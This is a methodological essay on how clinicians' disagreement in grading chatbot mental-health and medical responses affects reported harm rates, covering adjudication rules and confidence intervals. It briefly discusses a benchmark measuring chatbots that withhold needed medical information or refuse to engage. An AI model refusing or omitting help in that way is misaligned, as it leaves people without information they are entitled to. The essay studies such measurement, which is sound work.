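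Their best evidence is the boundaries factor, which measures how clearly a chatbot communicates its limits. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. C said in the interview that a response earned a high grade only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Careless mistakes could not produce 332 identical grades, so C and A clearly had different standards.

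But A and C may have differed in how they read the rubric rather than in clinical philosophy. The rubric's description of a 4 includes a "clear role statement" and, when warranted, a recommendation of professional care. C's rule is close to that wording, and A's is looser. The calibration meeting could have settled which reading to use. Alternatively, the rubric could have used two yes/no questions: whether the chatbot said it was an AI, and whether it recommended professional care. The psychiatrists could have answered both the same way while still disagreeing about how a chatbot should behave.

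Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha for this factor as a sign that when one psychiatrist graded high, the others systematically graded low. However, a constant difference in standards is enough to produce a negative alpha. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, although neither rater's grades would depend on the responses. Jafari and colleagues also report that C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A graded 4, but this adds little support for their interpretation because C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses.

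Another limitation of the interviews is that they show each psychiatrist could defend a standard, but not how consistently they applied it. After measuring the disagreements, the researchers asked the psychiatrists why their grades differed. People can often give a sensible reason for a grade afterwards, even if they would change the grade on rereading.

### Which way the harm scale runs

The case for coherent standards also assumes that a higher harm grade means more harm. Jafari and colleagues say that rater C graded quality lowest and harm highest, and conclude that C saw the responses as less helpful and more dangerous than the other two did.

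Their rubric runs in the opposite direction. A severity grade of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. In the methods section, 1 is also the worst grade and 5 the best on every factor, and the psychiatrists saw the full rubric on screen with each response. Jafari and colleagues call A the most lenient and C the strictest based on overall averages that include the harm grades without reversing them, which makes sense only if a higher grade is better. If higher had meant worse, average severity grades of around 4.3 would mean that the typical response from these models risked major harm, which is hard to believe.

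If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, C saw the least harm of the three and B the most. C was strict about empathy and disclaimers but lenient about danger. That can be coherent, because a psychiatrist may think a response inadequate without thinking it dangerous, but it is not the pattern that Jafari and colleagues describe. The interviews don't predict the order either. A, whose first concern was safety, graded harm more leniently than B, whose first concern was engagement. A's focus on safety could explain this if A passed any response that avoided active harm, but it could have explained equally well why A was the harshest of the three, had that been the result.

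The means also limit the share of responses each psychiatrist can have considered seriously harmful (grades 1 or 2). That share is at most 9% for C, whose mean was 4.73, and at most 35% for B, whose mean was 3.94. The actual shares could be much closer together. An evaluation that reports a rate of serious outcomes would need those shares, but the published tables give only means.

### How much bunched grades explain

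Mean severity was between 3.94 and 4.73, so most grades must have been near the harmless end of the scale, a case of restriction of range.

Across the four models, a severity grade was on average about 0.48 steps from the mean of the response's three grades, which suggests a variance of roughly 0.6 among the grades of a single response. For the ICC to be 0.186, the variance between responses must then be about 0.14, because 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.6) is about 0.19. This is a standard deviation of less than 0.4 steps. If the standard deviation between responses had been one step, the same disagreement among raters would have produced an ICC of 1 / (1 + 0.6), or about 0.63, which is good on Cicchetti's scheme. The real figure would probably be lower, since psychiatrists may disagree more about harmful responses than about harmless ones.

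Differences in overall strictness explain much less of the disagreement. The variance between the psychiatrists' mean severity grades is about 0.16, and removing it would raise the ICC only from 0.19 to about 0.24. Most of the disagreement was therefore about particular responses, with a psychiatrist stricter than a colleague on one response and more lenient on another. This could come from different ideas of harm, grading mistakes or a psychiatrist's own inconsistency.

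Bunching also helps explain why the severity and likelihood grades correlated at 0.914. A response with nothing harmful in it should receive a 5 on both scales, so a set of mostly harmless responses will produce a high correlation however the raters grade the rest. Jafari and colleagues instead take the correlation as evidence that the psychiatrists relied on one overall impression of risk. Under either explanation, evaluators who multiply severity by likelihood to get a risk score may be counting nearly the same judgement twice.

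### What three raters can show

The study shows that three qualified psychiatrists can disagree this much after a short calibration. It can't show how much psychiatrists in general disagree, because its confidence intervals apply only to these three. Jafari and colleagues describe the study as an existence proof and call for replication with other panels.

It is also impossible to separate a clinical standard from the psychiatrist who held it, because only one psychiatrist represented each standard. A habit peculiar to C, for example, would look the same as an effect of C's cultural orientation. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that each psychiatrist graded each response only once, so we don't know how consistent each one was. This matters because a rater may disagree with her own earlier ratings more than with her colleagues', as happened in the translation study by Zouhar and colleagues.

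With a larger panel that has many raters from each demographic group, researchers can check whether people agree more within groups than between them. *Annotation alignment* (2024) describes DICES, a set of chatbot conversations for which 112 crowdworkers from several racial and gender groups each rated the safety of every conversation. Jafari and colleagues cite the creators of DICES as finding that demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement.

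The same design could test the claim about clinical standards. Researchers could recruit ten psychiatrists of each orientation, have them state their orientation before they see any responses, and ask them to regrade some responses a month later. If orientation drives the grades, psychiatrists who share an orientation should agree with each other more than with the rest.

### Higher agreement on suicide conversations

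In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found much higher agreement on a similar subject. To validate VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal, they simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users played by language models. Three clinicians from a group of six graded each conversation on five questions, such as whether the chatbot checked for suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human care. The grades were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

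Alpha was 0.77 (interval 0.71 to 0.82), and all three clinicians agreed on 336 of the 450 judgements, or 74.7%. The grades were far more evenly spread than the psychiatrists' severity grades. About 34% were suboptimal, 31% best practice, 24% high potential for harm and 12% not relevant. Pairs of clinicians gave different grades 17% of the time, compared with 72% for two grades drawn at random. With the same 17% disagreement, alpha would have been only about 0.36 if 85% of the grades had been best practice, 10% suboptimal and 5% high potential for harm.

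Combining the five questions also raised alpha. Clinicians saw a high potential for harm in 4 of 270 ratings of whether the chatbot detected risk, but in 145 of 270 ratings of whether it confirmed the risk. When the questions are combined, random pairs of grades often come from different questions, which increases the expected disagreement and therefore alpha. Bentley and colleagues report that alpha varied between questions and had wider intervals when calculated for each question separately.

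The most useful difference for other evaluators is the rating form, which had 30 items with written definitions and determined the grades from the answers. Of the 322 grades of high potential for harm, 144 came from one failure, in which the chatbot did not establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Two clinicians can check a transcript for that failure without estimating how bad the consequences would be, because the people who wrote the rubric had already decided that it carries a high potential for harm. As in Allaf and Ozcan's orthodontic audit, agreement that a failure occurred doesn't show that the severity attached to it is right.

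The form also makes some disagreements larger, because one failed item is enough to lower a grade to the worst level. Clinicians who differ on a single item can therefore end up at opposite extremes. The most common disagreement, with 63 of 229 differing pairs, was between best practice and high potential for harm. These splits are a bigger problem for an evaluator who reports the share of conversations with a high potential for harm than the alpha of 0.77 suggests.

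All six clinicians trained together, received feedback after each set of 30 conversations, and worked for the same company, Spring Health. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared procedures and culture may have raised agreement, and they propose repeating the study with outside clinicians. Alpha barely changed, from 0.81 after the first set to 0.77 after the third, so the feedback did not increase agreement, though it may have kept the clinicians' ratings from diverging.

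### When nearly agreeing counts as agreeing

Some evaluations report high agreement because they give credit for close scores. *IatroBench*, by Gringras, tests whether chatbots withhold medical information that people need. Two physicians scored 100 responses for harm by omission on a scale from 0 (gives the user a workable way forward) to 4 (refuses to engage at all). They gave the same score to 69% of the responses and were within one point on 98%. Kappa was 0.326 without weights, 0.578 with linear weights and 0.788 with quadratic weights.

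Most of the scores were 0 or 1. If all of them had been, the three kappas would have been identical, because all disagreements on a two-value scale are the same size. The high weighted kappas must therefore come from a few responses that both physicians scored much higher. The physicians could recognise the worst omissions, but agreed much less on whether an ordinary response had a slight omission or none. One of them had also written the scenarios and reference answers, which the other had not seen.

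The two physicians' agreement holds only for the rubric they shared. Under that rubric, a refusal that referred the user to help they could actually use could score no more than 1. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored seven of the 100 responses, using different instructions based on a checklist of necessary actions. Its mean score was 1.43, while the physicians' means were 0.14 and 0.00. Seven responses are too few for a firm conclusion, and Gringras did not carry out the larger comparison he had registered in advance. Still, the physicians' agreement that there was almost no harm may reflect what the rubric counts as harm.

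*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive figure, 95.5% "concordance" among physicians on appropriate and inappropriate actions. Three physicians independently rated each of 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in 100 cases based on real requests for specialist advice. On their scale of 1 to 9, 7 or more means that a doctor should take the action, 3 or less means that a doctor should not, and anything in between is uncertain. The scale also incorporates WHO's degrees of harm.

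Three ratings count as concordant here if the highest and lowest are no more than two points apart. This rule comes from an established method for judging whether treatments are appropriate. It suits that purpose but is very lenient as a measure of agreement on severity. Any three ratings from 7 to 9, the top of the scale, are concordant. The design of the scale suggests that these points stand for mild, moderate and severe harm from leaving the action out. If so, physicians who choose three different severities still count as agreeing.

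If three physicians agree that an action is appropriate but choose 7, 8 or 9 at random, they will always be concordant, and they will be within one point of each other 15 times in 27, or 56%. Wu and colleagues call ratings within one point of each other perfect or near-perfect concordance. The actual figure was 84%, so the physicians did better than this kind of guessing, but by much less than 95.5% suggests. The 84% and 95.5% figures also leave out the uncertain actions, where disagreement is most likely.

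Wu and colleagues are more cautious about severe harm. They call its attribution "inherently noisy", and they classed an action as severe only if all three physicians did. This rule protects against one unusually strict physician but also lowers the number of errors counted as severe. If each physician independently recognised 80% of truly severe cases, all three would recognise only 51%.

### OpenAI's 71–77%

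In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users in serious mental-health situations. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability but reports neither kappa nor the share of responses the experts judged undesirable. Without that share, the percentages are hard to interpret. The table shows what kappa would be if two experts each labelled half, or a fifth, of the responses undesirable.

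| Agreement | Kappa if half are undesirable | Kappa if a fifth are undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 74% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.28 |

At 74% agreement, the experts' labels could therefore be moderately reliable or only slightly better than chance, depending on the share of responses they labelled undesirable. That share must average at least 13% across the two experts, because they disagreed on 26% of responses and each disagreement includes one undesirable label. OpenAI also chose difficult conversations, which makes a larger share more likely. If "fair" refers to Landis and Koch's kappa range of 0.21 to 0.40, 74% agreement would mean the experts labelled about 21% to 32% of responses undesirable.

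Kappa could also differ between the models. The experts found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. If they considered 40% of GPT-4o's responses and 20% of GPT-5's undesirable, and agreed on 74% in both cases, kappa would be 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.19 for GPT-5. OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the four counts for each model.

### Error to reduce or difference to preserve

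Evaluators usually treat disagreement as error that a clearer rubric, more training or more raters can reduce. Jafari and colleagues argue that some of it is legitimate professional difference, which evaluators should record instead of averaging away. They doubt that a correct grade always exists. As psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." They also expect further calibration to produce conformity, since experts who talk for long enough may adopt one another's views.

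The history of psychiatry gives this view some support. Jafari and colleagues note that poor agreement between clinicians was one reason for creating the standard American manual of diagnoses. Field trials of its fifth edition still found kappas from 0.20 to 0.78 across diagnoses, even though those clinicians were assessing patients rather than single chatbot replies. Better definitions evidently don't remove all disagreement. Random slips also can't explain the stable gaps between the psychiatrists' average grades.

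The evidence that rubrics matter is at least as strong. Ninety minutes of calibration for eight scales leaves about 11 minutes per scale. The VERA-MH clinicians had 30 defined items and reached an alpha of 0.77 on a sensitive subject, although the spread of their grades and their common employer account for some of that agreement. B told the interviewers that graders have to imagine who is receiving a response, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." A rubric that specified the recipient would remove this source of disagreement without psychiatrists having to change their clinical beliefs.

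B's remark about blood tests shows that nobody can check a grade directly, but one grade can still be more correct than another. If two psychiatrists expect very different numbers of people to come to harm when a thousand people in a similar state follow a chatbot's advice, they can't both be right, even if neither ever finds out. A told the interviewers that psychiatrists are only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk. If that figure is right, a good part of their disagreement about severity is uncertainty about facts, and preserving each opinion as a legitimate standard would make it look better founded than it is.

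Evidence about outcomes would help decide whether a chatbot should always remind users that it is an AI, but people would still have to weigh the users a reminder protects against those it drives away. More training can make raters agree, but only because someone has chosen the answer for them. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical standard before they grade, and that evaluators keep that standard with each grade. This is sensible for such questions if several raters share each standard. With one rater per standard, evaluators would also preserve that rater's mistakes.

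Evaluators can find out which kind of disagreement they have by clarifying the rubric and having the raters grade the disputed items again. If two raters understand the rubric the same way and each repeats their earlier grades, but they still differ from each other, the evaluators should report the share of serious outcomes under each rater's standard. For the invented overlap sample, that would mean publishing both 8% and 6%, along with the rule on which the raters differ.

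## Settling disagreements and fixing the final grade

A company deciding whether to release a chatbot usually needs one final grade for each response, even if it also publishes the share of responses each rater called severe. Adjudication is the procedure for turning differing grades into one. In the overlap sample, the clinicians agree that 5 of the 100 responses are severe and that 91 are not. Of the remaining four, the first clinician calls three severe and the second calls the other one severe. The final share of severe responses depends on how the company settles these four grades.

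| Rule for the final grade | Severe responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the first clinician's grade | 8 of 100 | 8% |
| Use the more severe grade (severe if either says so) | 9 of 100 | 9% |
| Use the less severe grade (severe only if both say so) | 5 of 100 | 5% |
| Ask an adjudicator, who calls two of the four severe | 7 of 100 | 7% |
| Drop the four disputed responses | 5 of 96 | 5.2% |

### What to do before settling anything

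The company should choose its rule before anyone sees the grades. Suppose it has promised to release the chatbot only if fewer than 6% of responses are severe. Someone who has seen the table can choose to count a response as severe only when both raters say so, and give a respectable reason for it. The written rule should state which disagreements go to adjudication, who decides them, what that person will see, and what happens if there is still a tie. *Prompt Framing and Evidence Requirement for AI-Generated Educational Responses in Dental Education* had five raters and named in advance the author who would break ties on one of its measures. This stops researchers from choosing a tie-breaker who will give them the answer they want, although it can't remove that author's bias.

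The company also has to calculate agreement before the clinicians discuss their grades. If they first agree on a grade for each of their 24 disagreements, kappa rises from 0.59 to 1, but their original grades are no more reliable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns about a similar mistake in its guidance on diagnostic tests. In its example, a new test and an existing one agree on 211 of 220 patients (95.9%). Analysts then run a third test on the nine disagreements and change the existing test's result wherever the third test contradicts it. Apparent agreement rises to 219 of 220 (99.5%). It could not have fallen, because the analysts never recheck the results that already matched. FDA says that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve apparent agreement.

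The original grades should stay in the file, with the final grade in a separate column. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents act safely, did this and left each annotator's labels unchanged after adjudication.

### Discussion to consensus

In a consensus discussion, the two clinicians see each other's grades for each disputed response, explain their reasons, reread the response and the rubric, and try to agree on a grade. Someone records the result and the reason for it. These discussions work well for correcting careless mistakes and show which parts of the rubric are unclear.

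The main weakness of settling disagreements by discussion is that the more senior or more stubborn clinician may win, whoever is right. Agreement within a pair may also be a poor guide to what another pair would decide. When physicians have reviewed hospital records in pairs, discussion has greatly improved agreement within pairs but barely improved agreement between them.

Discussion may not change scores much. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* compared the consensus scores of European research proposals with the averages of the reviewers' individual scores. The two scores differed by 10 points or more in only 1.5% of cases. In a severity evaluation, a small change can still matter if it moves a response across the threshold.

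Many evaluators discuss only some disagreements. In *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, two raters kept a score when they agreed on it, discussed one-point differences, and planned to send larger differences to a third rater. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* averaged its three raters' scores if they were less than two points apart. Otherwise, the raters discussed them, with a fourth expert available if needed.

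Neither procedure suits the overlap sample. Four of the clinicians' disagreements are two steps wide, but only one of those involves a severe grade. The other three disagreements about severe harm are one step wide, between moderate and severe. If the company coded the grades from 0 to 3 and averaged them, these three responses would each score 2.5. The severe share would then be 8% if the company rounded up and 5% if it rounded down. The programming language Python rounds 2.5 to 2 by default, so an analyst could round down without noticing.

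### A third rater

Sending a third rater only the disagreements that cross the threshold is more efficient than sending every disagreement. Hill (2001), in *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, tested this on school essays from Pennsylvania. Two separate teams of three scorers had graded every essay, so he could apply the same rule to both teams and compare their results. When he used the third score after any disagreement, 79% of essays needed it, and the share of essays that one team passed and the other failed fell only from 14.0% to 13.3%. When he used the third score only if one scorer passed an essay and the other failed it, 18% of essays needed it, and that share was 13%.

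For the company, this means four extra readings instead of 24. Hill measured consistency, however, and two teams can be consistently wrong.

The third rater can grade blind or with both grades and their reasons in view. Grading blind gives an independent third opinion. Seeing the reasons helps her catch a danger that only one clinician noticed, but it may also sway her. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, used both methods in turn. They asked medical experts to adjudicate possible factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Each expert judged a passage first, then read earlier reviewers' comments and could revise the judgement. Cecil and Freedman kept both judgements so they could count the changes. Some experts who had seen no error changed their minds after reading the comments, and the paper warns that a persuasive but incorrect comment could have the same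 effect.

The adjudicator should have no stake in the result. In *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management*, the primary author settled 61 disputed scores while able to see both sets of ratings. An outsider's decisions would have been more convincing. The rule should also specify whether an adjudicator may choose a grade that neither rater gave, such as moderate when one rater chose mild and the other severe.

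An adjudicator's decision is still one person's opinion. In Cecil and Freedman's study, two medical experts adjudicated the same 114 passages and reached opposite conclusions on 22 of them. Alpha was only 0.05, partly because the experts called nearly every passage an error, but the final labels for those 22 passages would still have depended on which expert made the decision.

### Majority and median

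With three raters, the final grade can be the one that at least two chose. If all three differ, the evaluators need another rule. Bentley and colleagues used the psychologist's grade, which they needed for only one of 450 judgements. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, all three raters chose different labels for 152 of 3,600 items, and a senior researcher settled those. Evaluators can avoid needing a second rule by using the median, or middle grade, as *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health* did. The median of three grades is severe only if at least two of them are severe, so the share of items graded severe is the same as with a majority vote.

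A majority vote prevents one careless or unusually strict rater from deciding a grade. Only responses that the first two raters disagree on need a blind third rating. If the first two agree on whether a response is severe, a third can't outvote them, so the share of responses graded severe is the same as if all three had rated everything.

The extra raters may also change few of the final grades. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, 113 judgements split two to one, and the psychologist was outvoted in only seven of them. Using the psychologist's grades alone would therefore have changed seven of the 450 final grades. If all three raters had been equally likely to dissent, the psychologist would have been outvoted about 38 times.

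The main objection to majority voting is that the dissenter may be right. If one of three raters is a pharmacist and only she recognises a dangerous drug combination, a majority vote discards the only correct grade. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a two-to-one split among three annotators could be one person's misreading or a real difference in where people set the threshold. A vote treats both cases the same way, so someone should read the dissenter's reasons, at least for severe grades.

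### The more severe or the less severe grade

When two raters disagree, the final grade can be either the more severe or the less severe of their two grades, and neither rule requires a third rater or another reading. Keeping the more severe grade, as Lopez and colleagues did, makes sense when missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, for example when the company is choosing which responses its safety team should examine. Keeping the less severe grade, as the audit of AI scribes did, suits a claim that at least a certain number of responses are severe, because one rater's overreaction can't add to the count.

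Both rules give biased estimates of how common severe responses are, and the bias grows with the number of raters. Suppose 8% of responses are truly severe, and each rater independently recognises 80% of them but also calls 5% of the others severe. One rater would report 11%. If one severe grade is enough to count a response as severe, two raters would report about 17% and three about 21%. If all raters must agree, two would report about 5% and three about 4%. Evaluations that use different numbers of raters are therefore hard to compare under either rule.

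The rule for settling disagreements can also change how systems compare. *X-AgentRed* (2026) had two AI models judge whether AI agents caused harm in test scenarios. When one judge's finding of harm was enough, GPT-5.6 Sol had a harm rate of 50.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 33.2%. When both judges had to agree, the rates were 19.6% and 18.0%. The gap shrank from about 17 percentage points to less than two. Human raters who disagreed as much would produce the same effect.

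The choice of rule can look less important than it is when only some of the responses have two grades. The first clinician graded 24 of the 300 responses outside the overlap sample as severe. If the company adds these to the final grades from the sample, using the more severe grade gives 33 of 400 (8.3%) and using the less severe grade gives 29 of 400 (7.3%). The gap shrinks from four points to one only because 300 responses have just one grade. The company should report the results for the 100 responses with two grades separately.

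### Reporting every grade

Evaluators can also keep the grades separate, either by reporting the share for each rater or by publishing every grade. Readers can then apply their own rule for combining the grades, and any dissenting grade remains visible. This is the best choice when raters hold different standards.

However, unmerged grades don't establish whether a chatbot passes a limit of 6%, and publishing them can expose the raters. For this reason, Kim, Tanase and Mallon kept individual annotations private in their study of disability harms, which comes next. A table with four counts (both severe, first only, second only, neither) usually reveals much less about individuals and still lets readers calculate the share of severe grades under most rules for merging them.

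### DisaBench

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) shows how much can depend on one adjudicator. The study tested how language models respond to questions about disability. One prompt asks how a blind person can cook an egg, and a harmful response would tell the user to touch the hot pan. Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4 each answered the same 175 prompts, giving 525 prompt-response pairs.

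Four annotators with experience of disability rated every prompt. On three severity scales (how urgent the situation is, its legal consequences and the harm to the person), alpha was between 0.43 and 0.56. These figures measure agreement about the prompts, so they don't show how well the annotators agreed on the severity of a response. On a separate 1-to-5 scale of how harmful a prompt was, the annotators' median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. This suggests that they had similar ideas of harm but differed in how strictly they rated it.

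Two of the four annotators then labelled each response harmful or safe without knowing which model had written it. Kappa averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. The annotators disagreed on 143 of the 525 pairs (27.2%). A fifth rater, also blind to the model, called 57 of these harmful and 86 safe.

Kim and colleagues report that 17.5% of the 382 agreed pairs were harmful, which is 67 pairs. Adding the adjudicator's 57 gives 124 of 525, or 23.6%. The same counts give the lowest and highest rates that any adjudicator could have produced:

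| Treatment of the 143 disputed pairs | Harmful pairs | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count all as safe | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
| Leave them out | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
| Use the adjudicator's decisions | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| Count all as harmful | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

The adjudicator was less strict than the annotators, even though the harm rate rose from 17.5% to 23.6% after adjudication. Each disputed pair has one harmful label and one safe label, so the harm rate across all the annotators' labels is halfway between the two bounds, at 26.4%. The final rate is lower than that because the adjudicator called only 40% of the disputed pairs harmful.

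This fits what Kim and colleagues say about the fifth rater, who had tested AI systems for failures but had no experience of disability, and who flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the type of harm. Kim and colleagues had recruited the annotators for that experience, so 23.6% may be too low by their own standard. The annotators may equally have been too quick to see harm. They included all the authors, who had helped to define the categories. Kim and colleagues recommend using several adjudicators, which would show how much the result depends on who adjudicates. Adjudication raised the rates for all three models by about six percentage points each and didn't change their order.

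The range from 12.8% to 40.0% shows how much of the result depends on disputed judgements. It is not a confidence interval, because it doesn't account for the choice of prompts. The FDA suggests a similar approach to unclear test results, calculating performance twice, first counting them all as positive and then all as negative. Evaluators should report both bounds next to any adjudicated rate.

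### Why dropping disputed items biases the rate

Leaving out disputed items may seem neutral, since it keeps only the labels that everyone accepts. It is neutral only if harm is as common among the disputed items as among the agreed ones. Let *d* be the share of items in dispute, *h* the share of disputed items that are harmful, and *a* the share of agreed items that are harmful. The rate for all the items is then higher than the rate for the agreed ones by:

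*d* × (*h* − *a*)

Using the adjudicator's decisions in DisaBench, this is 0.272 × (0.399 − 0.175), or 6.1 percentage points, the gap between 17.5% and 23.6%.

When harm is rare, *h* is nearly always larger than *a*, because each disputed item has at least one harmful rating and most agreed items have none. Dropping disputed items then makes a system look safer than it is. If most items are harmful, dropping the disputed ones makes the system look more harmful than it is. Suppose two raters agree that 75 of 100 responses are harmful and 10 are safe, and disagree on the other 15. Their average harm rate is 82.5%, but it rises to 88% when the disputed responses are dropped.

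In an extreme case from Cecil and Freedman, the first annotators agreed on 1,339 passages and marked only six of them (0.4%) as errors. Medical experts later adjudicated 834 passages, most of them disputed, and found errors in about 84%. Anyone who had kept only the agreed passages would have concluded that the chatbots made almost no mistakes.

### Mistakes that both raters make

The rules so far change only disputed grades, so the final share in the overlap sample must fall between 5% and 9%, regardless of how harmful the responses really are. If both clinicians overlooked a dangerous drug interaction in three of the 91 responses that neither called severe, discussion, voting or adjudication would not catch it, because nobody would look at those responses again. The upper bound of 40.0% in DisaBench also leaves out harms that both annotators missed. Both called 315 pairs safe, and if they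 missed a harm in 5% of these, the highest possible rate would be 43%.

FDA's example gives the true condition of all 220 patients, so it shows how resolving only the disagreements affects a rate. Of these patients, 51 have the disease. Both tests miss the same six of them, and both wrongly flag the same healthy patient. If analysts use a third test that is always right, but only on the nine disagreements, they count 46 patients with the disease instead of 51.

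Cecil and Freedman sent their adjudicators the 402 passages on which the annotators disagreed and another 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged. An adjudicator who saw only the 402 would have missed any errors in the other 389. *When raters disagree, then what* reports a similar problem with a speaking test from 1997, where a third rating settled obvious disagreements but could miss other unusual ratings.

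The FDA recommends checking at least some of the cases on which the first two results agree against the best available standard. The company could give an expert panel the four disputed responses, the five that both clinicians called severe, and a random 30 of the other 91, shuffled together and without the earlier grades. If the panel called one of the 30 severe, the company could estimate that both clinicians had missed about three severe responses among the 91, since each of the 30 represents about three. That is nearly as many as the four they disagreed about.

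## Putting a confidence interval on the share of serious outcomes

Once the company has a final grade for every response, it can report the share that are severe. For simplicity, this example uses the first clinician's grades, with 32 severe responses out of 400, or 8%. If the company repeated the evaluation, it would get a somewhat different share. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates compatible with the data, and its width depends on whether a repeat would use the same prompts or new ones.

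### What the 8% is a share of

Suppose the 32 severe responses came from 12 of the 40 prompts. One prompt had seven severe responses out of ten, and another had six. The other ten prompts had 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

The company could then report that 8% of responses were severe or that 30% of prompts (12 of 40) produced at least one severe response. The second figure means little unless the report also gives the number of tries per prompt, because more prompts would probably have produced a severe response if the company had tried each one 20 times.

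The company can't work out a rate per conversation or per user from its 400 responses, because it would need to know how many questions people ask and whether the dangerous ones tend to come from the same people.

The interval also applies only to a particular population of prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. The calculation depends on this assumption, but staff usually write the prompts themselves. An interval for the 8% then describes other prompts that the same people might have written in the same way, not the questions that the public sends. If a fifth of real questions resembled the worst prompt, where seven of ten responses were severe, at least 14% of real answers would be severe, and no interval calculated from the 40 prompts would show this.

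### What "95%" means

The 95% describes the method rather than any single interval, which either contains the true rate or doesn't. If the company repeated the whole evaluation many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

People often read a 95% interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this describes a Bayesian credible interval, which starts from an assumption about how likely each rate was before the evaluation. They assume that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. This uniform assumption is convenient, but few people who test a health chatbot think a severe rate of 90% is as likely as one of 2%.

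If the evaluation were repeated, the new result would fall inside the first 95% interval only about 83% of the time, because the repeat has its own random error. The interval accounts only for random variation in which prompts and responses were sampled, so it would be just as narrow if the clinician had graded every response too strictly.

### The Wald, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

Most textbooks begin with the Wald interval. If *p* is the observed share and *n* the number of responses, it is:

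*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

For 32 of 400, the square root is 0.0136, so the interval runs from 5.3% to 10.7%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations is roughly normally distributed.

The Wald interval uses the observed 8% to calculate the standard error, although the error really depends on the unknown true rate. The Wilson interval avoids this by checking each possible true rate with that rate's own standard error. At a true rate of 5.4%, for example, the standard error for 400 responses is 1.13 percentage points, so shares above 7.6% would be surprising. The Wilson interval therefore excludes 5.4%, while the Wald interval includes it. With *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

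[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives an interval of 5.7% to 11.1%. It extends further above 8% than below it because a rate near zero has more room to be higher than lower.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the true rate at which 32 or fewer severe responses would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which 32 or more would. Over repeated samples, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary.

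| Severe responses | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of 400 | 5.3% to 10.7% | 5.7% to 11.1% | 5.5% to 11.1% |
| 4 of 50 | 0.5% to 15.5% | 3.2% to 18.8% | 2.2% to 19.2% |
| 1 of 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |

The Wald interval is unreliable when serious outcomes are rare. With one severe response in 50, it includes impossible negative rates, and with none it runs from 0% to 0%, as if the rate were known exactly. If the true rate is 2% and an evaluator grades 50 independent responses, there will be no severe responses about 36% of the time. Across all possible results, the nominal 95% Wald interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval and 98% for the Clopper–Pearson interval.

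Bowyer and colleagues measured the same failure by simulating evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is modest because they drew the true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so most were far from zero. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. For small evaluations, they recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Miller recommends Wald intervals and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple designs, but assumes a large number of questions, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. For severity ratings, the number of severe items matters as much as the total, so an evaluation of 1,000 responses with two severe ones still needs a Wilson interval.

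### When no response is severe

If none of 50 responses is severe, the true rate could still be several per cent. The quickest way to find an upper limit is the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of responses. For 50 responses it gives 6%, while the upper limits of the two-sided Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are both 7.1%.

The difference comes from how each method divides the 5% chance of error. The rule of three approximates the rate at which 50 harmless responses in a row would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *r*)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives 5.8%, which the rule rounds up to 6%. A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit comes from (1 − *r*)⁵⁰ = 0.025, which gives 7.1%. A one-sided limit is reasonable here because no rate can be below zero, but evaluators should say which kind they report. Otherwise, a system with a one-sided limit will look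 safer than a system with a two-sided limit, even if their data are identical.

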